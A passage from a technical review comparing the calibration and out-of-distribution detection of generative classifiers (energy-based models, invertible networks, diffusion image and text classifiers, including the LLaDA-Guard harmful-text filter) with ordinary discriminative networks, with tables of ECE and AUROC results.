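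This tests ranking, though, and the main text gives no ECE or NLL. A vote share of 60% for melanoma means that 60% of the random noise draws favoured that label, not that 60% of such lesions are melanomas. If the model has learned something wrong about a type of lesion, nearly all the draws may agree on the wrong label. One could check calibration on the same test data by comparing vote shares with how often the label is right.

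Evidence on calibration is scarce even among recent papers. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (He, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model only to extract features for an ordinary object detector, whose output layer is discriminative. The clearest figure comes from text. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports that the raw log-odds of a diffusion language model typically had an ECE between 0.4 and 0.7 before correction. Image models may behave differently, but errors that large are consistent with the problem of scale. For now, there is no good evidence that diffusion image classifiers are better calibrated than ordinary networks.

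### Modelling the input without a variational bound

If modelling the input improves calibration by itself, generative models without a variational bound should show it too. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, which introduced such a model in 2019, starts from an ordinary classifier and reinterprets its class scores. If z_y(x) is the score of class y for picture x, the joint density of picture and label is

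p(x, y) = exp(z_y(x)) / C

where the constant C makes the total equal to one. Dividing by p(x) gives the usual softmax, so the model classifies as before. But the scores now also determine how probable the picture is. Scores of 12 and 10 give the same class probabilities as scores of 2 and 0, but they make the picture about 22,000 times as likely. Ordinary training is indifferent between the two. The joint energy-based model, or JEM, is trained to raise both log p(y|x) and log p(x). Since C is infeasible to compute, training repeatedly generates pictures from the model, lowers their scores and raises those of real pictures.

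On CIFAR-100, *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reports an accuracy of 72.2% for JEM and 74.2% for an ordinary network of the same architecture. The ordinary network was highly overconfident, while JEM was "nearly perfectly calibrated".

Later papers also found a large improvement on CIFAR-100, but a less perfect result. *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (2021) compared JEM with its own generative classifier, GMMC, and *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models* (2022) compared it with an improved version called SADA-JEM:

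| Data | ECE, ordinary network | ECE, JEM | ECE, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.5% | 4.2% | 2.04% (SADA-JEM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.32% | 4.87% | 7.80% (GMMC) |
| SVHN | 1.91% | 2.08% | 0.93% (GMMC) |

*JEM++* (2021), another improved version of JEM, had an ECE of 2.35% on CIFAR-10. JEM helped most where the ordinary network was most overconfident. It did not help on SVHN, where there was little overconfidence to correct.

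These energy-based models have no variational bound, so a bound is not necessary for better calibration. A full model of the input also seems unnecessary. *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023) keeps the energy-based approach but drops the generative part. The resulting ECE was 2.5 times lower than that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 times lower on CIFAR-100. Training took 15 hours per model, compared with 85 for JEM and 7.5 for an ordinary network. Since calibration improved without image generation, the benefit probably comes from the constraint that the extra loss puts on the class scores.

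Invertible networks allow a cleaner test of Bayes' rule. Such a network turns a picture into a code of the same size, from which one can recover the picture exactly. The density of the picture is then also exact:

log p(x | y) = log p(z | y) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the code with respect to the picture. If all classes share one network, the last term is the same for each of them and cancels in Bayes' rule. The unequal gaps that can distort a variational classifier's probabilities cannot arise. IB-INN, the model in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020), trains an invertible network with a form of the information bottleneck that becomes exact in the limit. The paper concludes that IB-INN gives high-quality uncertainties, with almost the accuracy of standard networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.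 That is a further sign that a generative classifier can do well without a variational bound.

Argouarc'h, Desbouvries and colleagues (2024), in *Generative vs. Discriminative Modeling Under the Lens of Uncertainty Quantification*, also built their generative classifier mainly from invertible layers. They compared it with an ordinary network of similar size on simplified versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST. Both models averaged their predictions over several sets of weights. Despite the title, the classification experiments report only accuracy:

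| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary network | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Same class frequencies in training and test data | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| Different class frequencies | 70.0% | 84.8% |
| Few labelled examples | 76.2% | 83.7% |

The second row is also relevant to calibration. Argouarc'h and colleagues set the generative classifier's prior to the class frequencies in the test data. The ordinary network had learned the training frequencies, so its probabilities favoured classes that were common in training but rare in the test data. Patrone and Kearsley explain that anyone who knows both sets of frequencies can make the same correction to an ordinary classifier by rescaling its probabilities, but Argouarc'h and colleagues did not do this. The advantage in the third row is harder to reproduce with an ordinary classifier, because the generative model also learned from the unlabelled test pictures.

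### Where the true label frequencies are known

Most image datasets have one label per picture, so researchers can check stated probabilities only across many pictures. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (2018) checks them more directly, using segmentation. Segmentation means labelling every pixel, for example to outline a tumour, and some pictures have several reasonable outlines. When the probability of each outline is known, researchers can sample many segmentations from a model and compare how often each outline appears with its known probability.

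The Probabilistic U-Net combines a standard segmentation network, the U-Net, with a random code trained on a variational bound. Each draw of the code produces one complete segmentation. The model is a variational latent-variable classifier applied to all the pixels at once.

A random code has an advantage when labelling pixels. Suppose a doubtful patch of 1,000 pixels is either all tumour, with probability 30%, or all healthy tissue. An ordinary network can assign 30% to every pixel and be perfectly calibrated on each one, but sampling the pixels independently gives a speckled patch that no expert would draw, with practically no chance of getting the whole tumour. A single random code can switch all 1,000 pixels together. It doesn't have this advantage in classifying a whole image, because there is only one label and a softmax can already express any set of probabilities for it.

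The paper matches each sampled segmentation to the most similar true one and compares the frequencies. It also checks how often each label appears at each pixel. The Probabilistic U-Net reproduced the true frequencies better than the alternatives, which included a U-Net with dropout and an ensemble of U-Nets. Dropout and ensembles mainly represent uncertainty about the network's weights, whereas the ambiguity here is in the images and would remain even with unlimited training data.

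The test counts every sample towards its nearest true segmentation, so the frequencies can be right even when the outlines are poor. The result is still probably the best evidence that a variational image model can learn realistic probabilities, and it comes from a task where an ordinary network cannot express them.

### Small datasets and uncorrected baselines

Most comparisons that report an ECE for both variational and ordinary classifiers use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house-number images or Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Nearly all the ordinary networks in these comparisons are overconfident. Several newer networks trained on the full ImageNet are underconfident, so a method that works by lowering confidence would make their calibration worse. None of these comparisons shows how a variational approach would affect the calibration of a network like ConvNeXt.

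The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. On CIFAR-100, JEM and the WideResNet with Variational Classification have almost the same ECE, at 4.87% and 4.8%. JEM appears to cut the error by a factor of 4.6 and Variational Classification by only 2.3, because the ordinary network had an ECE of 22.3% in the JEM study and 11.1% in the other. Comparing each model's ECE with that of a temperature-scaled network would be more informative and would take almost no extra work.

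One objection to that standard is that temperature scaling needs held-out data, which may be unavailable when labelled pictures are scarce. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) omits temperature scaling for this reason. The objection has some force with a few dozen examples per class, although fitting a single number should require far fewer pictures than the 5,000 that Guo and colleagues used. The same paper shows that non-variational methods can compete with variational models even when data are scarce. Its new training loss, which works with ordinary ResNets, had the lowest ECE in five of six small-data settings. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training pictures, where focal loss was slightly better calibrated but more than a percentage point less accurate.

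## Generative and discriminative text classifiers compared

Text offers newer and more direct tests of variational classifiers than images do. Three recent studies classified text with masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words using a training loss derived from a variational bound. At first sight, the results conflict. In one study, a diffusion model that filters harmful text had a lower average ECE than twelve ordinary filters. In another, the raw probabilities of diffusion models were typically off by 40 to 70 percentage points. The largest study has no calibration figures for its diffusion model.

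### Scoring a text under each label

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each text, and the network learns to predict them from the rest.

To use such a model as a generative classifier, one writes a candidate label beside the text, hides part of the text but not the label, and measures how much probability the network gives to the hidden tokens. After repeating this for every label, one picks the label under which the text is easiest to predict. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, estimate log p(x|y) as

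ℓ(x | y) = (1/K) Σₖ (L / |Sₖ|) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens, y)

Here L is the number of tokens in the text, K is the number of rounds, and the inner sum runs over the set Sₖ of tokens hidden in round k. The factor L/|Sₖ| scales each round's sum up to the whole text. For example, if a round hides 5 of 20 tokens, their sum is multiplied by four.

When the share of hidden tokens varies evenly from almost none to all, the average over many rounds is a variational bound on log p(x|y). Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) prove in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that this bound equals the average log-likelihood over all the orders in which the network can fill in the blanks. Suppose a two-word text has probability 0.08 when the network fills in the first word first, and 0.02 in the other order. If the order is random, the text has probability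 0.05, whose logarithm is −3.00, but the average of the logarithms for the two orders is −3.22. The gap of 0.22 nats would be zero if both orders gave the same probability.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, cite earlier work to argue that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is negligible in a well-trained model. Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, consider probabilities based on the bound unreliable estimates of a text's likelihood. Neither paper tests whether the gap is the same under every label, which is what matters for classification.

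When the two labels are equally common, the logistic function turns the difference between their scores into a probability. If a message scores −61.2 as harmful and −63.4 as harmless, the difference is 2.2 and the probability that it is harmful is 90%. If one label is more common, Bayes' rule shifts the log-odds toward it.

A simpler way to classify with the same network is to show it the whole text, hide only the label, and have it predict the probability of each label. This takes a single pass and gives p(y|x) directly, so it is a discriminative use of a generative model. Of the three studies, only the one on filtering harmful text uses a diffusion model to score the text under each label.

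### 2,835 training runs

*Generative or Discriminative?* compares five types of model on nine datasets of news, tweets and film reviews. The comparison covers seven amounts of training data, three network sizes and three random starts, for a total of 2,835 training runs. Every network started from random weights, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the results.

| Model type | What training asks it to predict | How it chooses a label |
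|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The label | Softmax over the labels |
| Masked language model | A random 15% of the tokens | Fills in the hidden label |
| Autoregressive, label first | Each token of the text, given the label and the tokens before it | Compares the likelihood of the text under each label |
| Autoregressive, label last | Each next token, ending with the label | Predicts the label as the next token |
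| Diffusion | Hidden tokens, at varying rates | Fills in the hidden label |

Only the label-first autoregressive model is a generative classifier in the strict sense, and it has an exact likelihood instead of a variational bound.

The paper's main calibration results are for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences labelled in five classes from very negative to very positive. The encoder was well calibrated at every amount of training data, from 128 sentences to the full 8,544. The masked language model matched it only when data were plentiful. The results for the two autoregressive models favour the generative approach. With 12 layers and few training examples, the label-first version was better calibrated than the label-last version on seven of the nine datasets. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and some were worse.

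The encoder's good result with very little data may not mean much. Even with batches of 32, the smallest size the researchers tried, 30 passes through 128 sentences give only 120 updates, starting from random weights. A network that has learned so little may predict little more than the base rates, which gives a low ECE. The study reports no NLL or Brier score, which would reveal this. The masked language model trained for 200 passes, so it also had more opportunity to become overconfident. Chance matters too, because there are only 1,101 test sentences. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 40% of the time can have an expected ECE as high as 4.6% with 15 bins.

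With six layers and few examples, the diffusion model was the most accurate of the five types on all nine datasets. But the researchers did not compute its ECE, because in their setup the masking process "produces only binary outputs rather than soft probabilities". Another type of noise would have given probabilities, but it made the model slightly less accurate.

The theory of Ou and colleagues suggests that the probabilities were available after all. This type of diffusion model outputs a score for every token that could fill a blank, and they prove that the ideal score is

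score = [m / (1 − m)] · p(token | visible tokens)

where m is the probability that a token is still visible at that stage of the masking. If m is 0.2, the factor is 0.25. Scores of 0.15 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative" then stand for probabilities of 60% and 20%, with the remaining 20% on words that are not labels. Leaving those words out gives 75% and 25%. The missing result therefore seems to come from how the study read the model's output, not from a limitation of diffusion models.

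### A filter for harmful text

LLaDA-Guard, the model in *Safety Reconstructed*, decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply is harmful. Companies run such filters, called guard models, alongside their chatbots. Most guards read the conversation and predict a single word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead scores the text under each label. It is a fine-tuned version of LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion weights.

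Lek and colleagues compared it with 12 other guards on seven public test sets. The table shows the averages for LLaDA-Guard and four of the others:

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 0.0875 | 0.0845 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 0.0951 | 0.0984 | 0.474 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.1091 | 0.1037 | 0.479 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 0.1181 | 0.1081 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.1384 | 0.1129 | 0.483 |

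LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three measures, so its low ECE does not come from uninformative probabilities. Qwen3Guard is slightly better than LLaDA-Guard at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, so its worse Brier score and NLL probably reflect poorer calibration.

LLaDA-Guard's advantage varies across the seven test sets, and it had the lowest ECE of all the guards on only one. Its ECE was lower than Qwen3Guard's on six, but Llama Guard 3 came within 0.008 of it on average and had half its ECE or less on two sets. One of those two consists entirely of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. The guards were also trained on different data, under different definitions of harm, so some of the measured ECE may reflect disagreement over those definitions. None of the guards in the table had a temperature fitted to held-out data.

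It is also unclear whether the generative approach is responsible. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −log p(correct label | text) − λ · ℓ(text | correct label)

The probability in the first part is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores, so this part is the ordinary discriminative loss. It rewards the model for separating the labels and for getting the probabilities right. The second part rewards the model for predicting the text well under the correct label, and λ sets its weight. If λ were zero, LLaDA-Guard would be a discriminative classifier that computes its output in an unusual way. Lek and colleagues did not train versions with only one of the two parts.

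The baselines also use other underlying models, so the best available control is an ablation in an appendix. It keeps LLaDA-Guard's weights but hides the verdict instead of the text, and uses the probabilities the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe". Averaged over five test sets, scoring the text rather than the verdict raised the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that are flagged, from 0.792 to 0.833. The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking, rose from 0.889 to 0.916.

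These figures favour scoring the text, but they measure detection, and the ablation includes no ECE, Brier score or NLL. The comparison is also unfair, because the weights were fine-tuned to reconstruct text under a given label, and the ablation then used them to predict the verdict. A fair test would compare the guard's calibration with that of a second copy of LLaDA, fine-tuned on the same 40,000 examples to predict the verdict. Without that test, the study shows that a guard built on class-conditional scoring can be well calibrated, but not that the scoring method causes the good calibration.

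### A diffusion model without training for the task

*Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, from August 2026, used LLaDA and a similar model called Dream without fine-tuning. Each text in its six datasets can have several labels, or sometimes none. For each label, the prompt has a question about whether the document expresses it, followed by a blank, and the score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" in that blank. The paper gives the raw ECE of 0.4 to 0.7 as a typical range in one sentence of an appendix, without breaking it down by dataset or model.

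An error of that size is less surprising than it looks, because most labels rarely apply. In a collection of Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels, the average comment has 1.8 of them, so each label applies to about 6% of comments on average. In a set of comments labeled for six types of toxicity, the average is about 3%. A model that gave every label a probability of 50% would have an average gap of about 45 percentage points between predicted probability and actual frequency.

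The raw scores can be far off. When LLaDA filled in the answers for all 28 emotions in one prompt, it gave admiration, the first label on the list, average log-odds of 1.13, equivalent to a probability of 76%. The true share was about 5%. Reordering the labels moved the bias to whichever came first. Asking about one label at a time removes this position effect, but the wording of the question still matters a lot. On news articles, asking about the "main topic" instead of what the document "expresses" raised F1 from 0.606 to 0.805 in one run.

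### Why the results differ

The two studies with figures for diffusion models measured quite different things:

| | Lek and colleagues | *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden part | Part of the text | A yes-or-no answer |
| Examples used for fine-tuning | 40,000 | None |
| Random masks when predicting | Yes | No |
| ECE | 0.0875 on average | Typically 0.4 to 0.7 |

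Training on the label probably explains most of the gap between the two classifiers. The discriminative part of LLaDA-Guard's loss is a proper scoring rule, so fine-tuning corrects log-odds that are generally too high or too large in magnitude. Without fine-tuning, the probability of "yes" reflects how often that word answered similar questions in the model's earlier training, which need not match how often a Reddit comment expresses admiration.

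The same factor could explain why the masked language model in *Generative or Discriminative?* needed more data than the encoder. The encoder is trained only to predict the label. If the masked language model's training hides the label as often as any other token, the label contributes to the loss in only about 15% of passes, and most of the loss comes from predicting other words.

**The length of the text** matters when the score is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the model's errors favour one label by an average of 0.02 nats per token. On a 25-token sentence they add up to 0.5 nats, which raises a probability of 50% to 62%. On a film review of 314 tokens, the average length in one of the nine datasets, they add up to 6.3 nats and raise it to 99.8%. Errors that vary randomly from token to token partly cancel, but their total still grows with length. Individual token probabilities can therefore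 look well calibrated even when their sum is badly wrong. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes the calibration of individual token probabilities from that of a whole generated text.

Dividing the score by the number of tokens does not solve this. Vazhentsev and colleagues use that adjustment to compare generated texts of different lengths. In a classifier it would act as a temperature equal to the length. A difference of 2.5 nats on a 25-token text would shrink to 0.1, and the confidence would fall from 92% to 52%. Training with LLaDA-Guard's loss can keep long texts from getting extreme scores, but training a model only to predict text does nothing to discourage them. Neither study reports calibration separately for short and long texts, which would be a simple test.

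**Estimator noise**, which comes from the random choice of hidden tokens, tends to make a classifier overconfident about texts that are hard to decide. Suppose the true log-odds are zero, so both labels are equally likely, but the estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The classifier's average confidence is then 78%, although it is right only half the time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimated bound is inversely proportional to the number of masks. With 16 times as many masks, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the average confidence 60%.

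Zhu and colleagues also reduce noise by using the same masks for both estimates when they subtract one from the other, and the same method can be used to compare labels. If each label's score has a standard deviation of 10 nats and the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 14 nats. If shared masks give the scores a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 1.4 nats.

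LLaDA-Guard normally uses three masks per label, each hiding 15% of the text, so it tests at most nine tokens of a 20-token prompt. In a separate validation test, Lek and colleagues found that averaging over several masks consistently gave a lower ECE than using one, which suggests that noise from the random choice of masks affects calibration. This noise cannot explain the high ECE in the training-free study, because hiding a single answer involves no random choice.

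The fixed rate of 15% avoids some noise, but the score no longer estimates the variational bound. Suppose a text repeats one clue ten times. Naive Bayes would count the clue ten times, while the full bound counts it once, because only the first copy filled in is hard to predict. If each round hides one or two copies, the model can predict them from the visible copies under either label, so the difference between the labels' scores is zero and the clue is not counted at all. LLaDA-Guard's fine-tuning can partly compensate by enlarging the remaining differences, so its good calibration is weak evidence about the bound itself.

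A fitted threshold can make a badly calibrated model useful without calibrating it. The training-free study used 200 labelled examples to choose the combination of temperature and "yes" threshold with the best F1. The paper calls this calibration, but a threshold changes only the decision. If a label applies to 5% of texts and the model always gives it 76%, then with a threshold of 0.8 the answer is always "no", which is right for 95% of texts, but the predicted probability is still wrong by 71 points. No temperature can correct this, because dividing positive log-odds by any positive number leaves the probability above 50%. The correction would require subtracting about 4.1 from the log-odds. The study gives no ECE after tuning, so it does not show how well calibrated the model could become.

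Other methods do subtract a reference value. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) compares several that take this value from an input without content, from random words, or from the average over a batch of test texts. It counts a correction as successful if the share of positive predictions returns to between 20% and 80%. This test is reasonable when the two labels are about equally common and the model had been choosing one of them nearly every time. However, it does not measure whether the probabilities are right, and it would reject a perfectly calibrated classifier for a label that applies to 5% of texts.

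## Tests on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

Generative models that estimate the probability of an input, p(x), often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Many researchers had expected these models to give a low probability to anything unlike their training data, so that a program could decline to classify such an input instead of guessing. Calibration tests would not have measured this advantage. Generative training does help in some tests, but the benefit comes more from the model's internal representation or its accuracy than from the class probabilities it reports.

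### How detection differs from calibration

If a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look different but the possible diagnoses stay the same, so one can still compare a classifier's confidence with its accuracy, as Hekler and colleagues did with corrupted photographs. But if a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" receives a picture of an airplane, both labels are wrong, however well calibrated the classifier is on cats and dogs, and the useful response is to flag the picture.

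In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that a classifier's confidence is unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it reflects uncertainty about which label applies, not whether any label does. When they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same confidence it had for real trucks.

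Researchers usually score detection with the AUROC, which here is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate familiar inputs as stranger. Another common measure is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Using softmax confidence as the detector, Li and colleagues found that this share averaged 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three sets of unfamiliar pictures.

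Neither measure tests whether a probability is right. Suppose a detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs and rejects 90% of unfamiliar ones, and 1% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Of 10,000 inputs, it rejects 90 unfamiliar ones and 495 familiar ones, so only 15% of the rejected inputs are unfamiliar.

### House numbers that seem more likely than the training pictures

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of density model: a variational autoencoder, PixelCNN (which predicts one pixel at a time) and Glow (an invertible network with an exact likelihood). They measured Glow's likelihoods in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a higher likelihood:

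| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles gave house numbers the higher likelihood by 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per picture. The variational autoencoder and PixelCNN showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets. But a Glow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 pictures a lower likelihood. Pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per value. The reversal was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models hardly changed it.

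The variational bound cannot be the cause, because Glow and PixelCNN compute their likelihoods exactly. Part of the trouble is that detection requires more than p(x). By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar depend on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). The table gives a rough idea of this ratio for house numbers. The model trained on them assigns them a log-likelihood about 1,020 bits per picture higher than the CIFAR-10 model does. Anyone with both models could easily identify the house numbers, but in practice nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs to model.

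A better density model can even be a worse detector. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.86. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar data very poorly but has an AUROC of 0.92, because it assigns lower density to larger values.

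### Why simple pictures get high likelihoods

Nalisnick and colleagues first explained the reversal by variance. The house-number pictures in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less around them, so in the paper's words SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. If a model treats every pixel value as a standard normal variable, data with the same mean and 80% of the variance get a log-likelihood 0.1 nats higher per value on average, or 307 nats higher for a picture with 3,072 values. Making pictures greyer raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts.

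A later experiment counts against variance as the main cause. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added very faint noise to images of house numbers, which lowered the images' likelihood under Glow below that of CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise raised the pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but these figures fit a standard deviation of 0.0064, less than two steps on a 256-step brightness scale.) The original derivation covered only a restricted version of Glow, so it may still be right for that version.

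Another explanation is that the most likely single input can be very different from a typical one. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units from it, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower. Similarly, a very plain picture might be near the model's peak but be unlike a typical sample. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is either too low or too high. This method detected the unfamiliar data in several of the difficult cases.

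Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to complexity and correct the likelihood with an estimate of how complex the input is, such as the size of the compressed picture. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) contains a related account based on entropy, the average unpredictability of a dataset. For data from a distribution q and a model p,

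average of −log p(x) = entropy of q + KL(q ‖ p)

House numbers (SVHN) can therefore have a high likelihood even under a model that fits them badly, if their entropy is low enough. A Glow model trained on SVHN averages about 2.057 bits per value, and no model can average less than the entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057 bits. At least 0.332 of the 2.389 bits under the CIFAR-10 model must then come from the poor fit. This is much smaller than the 1.4 bits by which the two datasets differ when each has its own model.

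A model can assign such high likelihoods to house numbers and still never generate any because probability is density times volume, as Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Simple pictures vary in fewer independent ways, so they can occupy an extremely thin region of the space of all pictures. Suppose, in three dimensions, that familiar data fill a sheet about one unit long and wide but 0.0001 units thick, while unfamiliar data fill a thread of the same length and thickness. A model can give the thread ten times the density of the sheet and still draw only about one sample in 1,000 from it.

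The choice of prior may matter too. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that variational autoencoders and Glow usually assume a single normal distribution of codes, although real data may form several clusters. Replacing it with a mixture of distributions lowered the likelihood of unfamiliar pictures on two pairs of datasets.

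These accounts are partly compatible, and the ones based on entropy and geometry show how the reversal is possible. They do not fully explain why training so often produces it. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on the single training picture with the lowest likelihood, a complex one, and the new model still ranked simple test pictures highest. Its ranking correlated at 0.84 to 0.89 with that of the model trained on all of CIFAR-10. Simple training examples can't explain the simple pictures' high likelihood, because the new model was trained on none. For PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the correlation after training on one picture was only 0.13. Lu and colleagues consider the cause an open problem.

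### Tests with diffusion models

Diffusion models generate much better pictures than the models of 2018, but their likelihoods have the same problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that the complexity of a picture strongly affects the parts of the variational bound that come from low noise levels. Li and colleagues found that the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, also failed to detect unfamiliar pictures.

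Kamkari and colleagues combined a diffusion model's likelihood with an estimate of the number of independent ways in which a picture can vary, according to the model. Their detector accepts a picture only if both numbers are high enough. The table shows its AUROC:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Likelihood alone | Both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.360 | 0.648 |
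| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The model evidently contains information that separates the datasets, but its likelihood alone does not reveal it. The improved figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which a user could not find without examples of the unfamiliar data. Corrections can also make detection worse where the likelihood already works. In the same study, the complexity correction raised the AUROC of an invertible network from 0.063 to 0.835 when CIFAR-10 was familiar and SVHN was not, but lowered it from 0.987 to 0.771 when the datasets were swapped.

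Recent work on data other than photographs has produced similar results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) held out whole families of proteins from training. The diffusion model's likelihoods correctly ranked the families by unfamiliarity in eight of nine datasets, but they overlapped too much with those of the training data to separate individual cases reliably. Adding measurements of the path along which the model turns a sample into noise made detection significantly more accurate. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a distortion that smoothed recordings of brain activity raised their likelihood, and the most distorted recordings had the highest likelihood.

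Another approach is to check the input and the proposed label together. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) treated trucks as the unfamiliar class in CIFAR-10 and used a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of a classifier's predictions. In one example, the classifier confidently gave a truck the wrong label, but the likelihood was much lower than for confident, correct predictions. The paper illustrates this with individual pictures, so the evidence is only suggestive.

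A factor common to every label cancels in Bayes' rule, so none of these failures shows that a diffusion classifier's class probabilities are wrong. The same cancellation means that those probabilities can be as misleading about an airplane as an ordinary network's.

### Disagreement between Bayesian autoencoders

In *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, Glazunov and Zarras (2022) gave variational autoencoders a distribution over the decoder's weights. They obtained it in three ways: variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a sampling method), and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights that training passes through. They drew 200 models from each distribution and calculated two scores for every picture, the average likelihood and the standard deviation of the log-likelihood across the models.

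| Source of the weights | Clothing vs digits, average | Clothing vs digits, spread | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, average | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.404 | 0.996 | 0.597 | 0.900 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.404 | 0.996 | 0.604 | 0.925 |
| SWAG | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.603 | 0.713 |

The figures are AUROCs, with the first dataset in each pair used for training. With variational inference or Monte Carlo, the average of the likelihoods detected unfamiliar pictures poorly, as Nalisnick and colleagues had found with five Glow models, but their spread across models worked very well. An unfamiliar picture can have a high likelihood under every model, but its likelihoods can still vary much more between models than those of a familiar picture. The spread was also the best or nearly the best score when Glazunov and Zarras swapped the familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

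The spread is not a safe choice with every method. With SWAG, it did much worse than chance on digits, while a score based on the entropy of the models' relative likelihoods did better, at 0.825. Glazunov and Zarras chose their two new scores after seeing how existing ones performed, and they tested only two pairs of datasets, each in both directions. A test on data not used to choose the scores would be more convincing.

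More training data might also weaken this kind of detector, because the plausible weights become more alike. Li and colleagues observed that a classifier with uncertainty in its last layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures as its training set grew. It is unclear whether the same would happen with these autoencoders.

### Three classifiers on matched networks

Mundt and colleagues ran the most direct test of the variational constructions. They trained an ordinary classifier, a variational classifier with a random code of 60 numbers, and a generative version that adds a decoder to the variational one. All three used the same 14-layer residual network design. Their accuracies on Fashion-MNIST were 93.4%, 93.7% and 93.6%, so differences in detection do not come from differences in accuracy.

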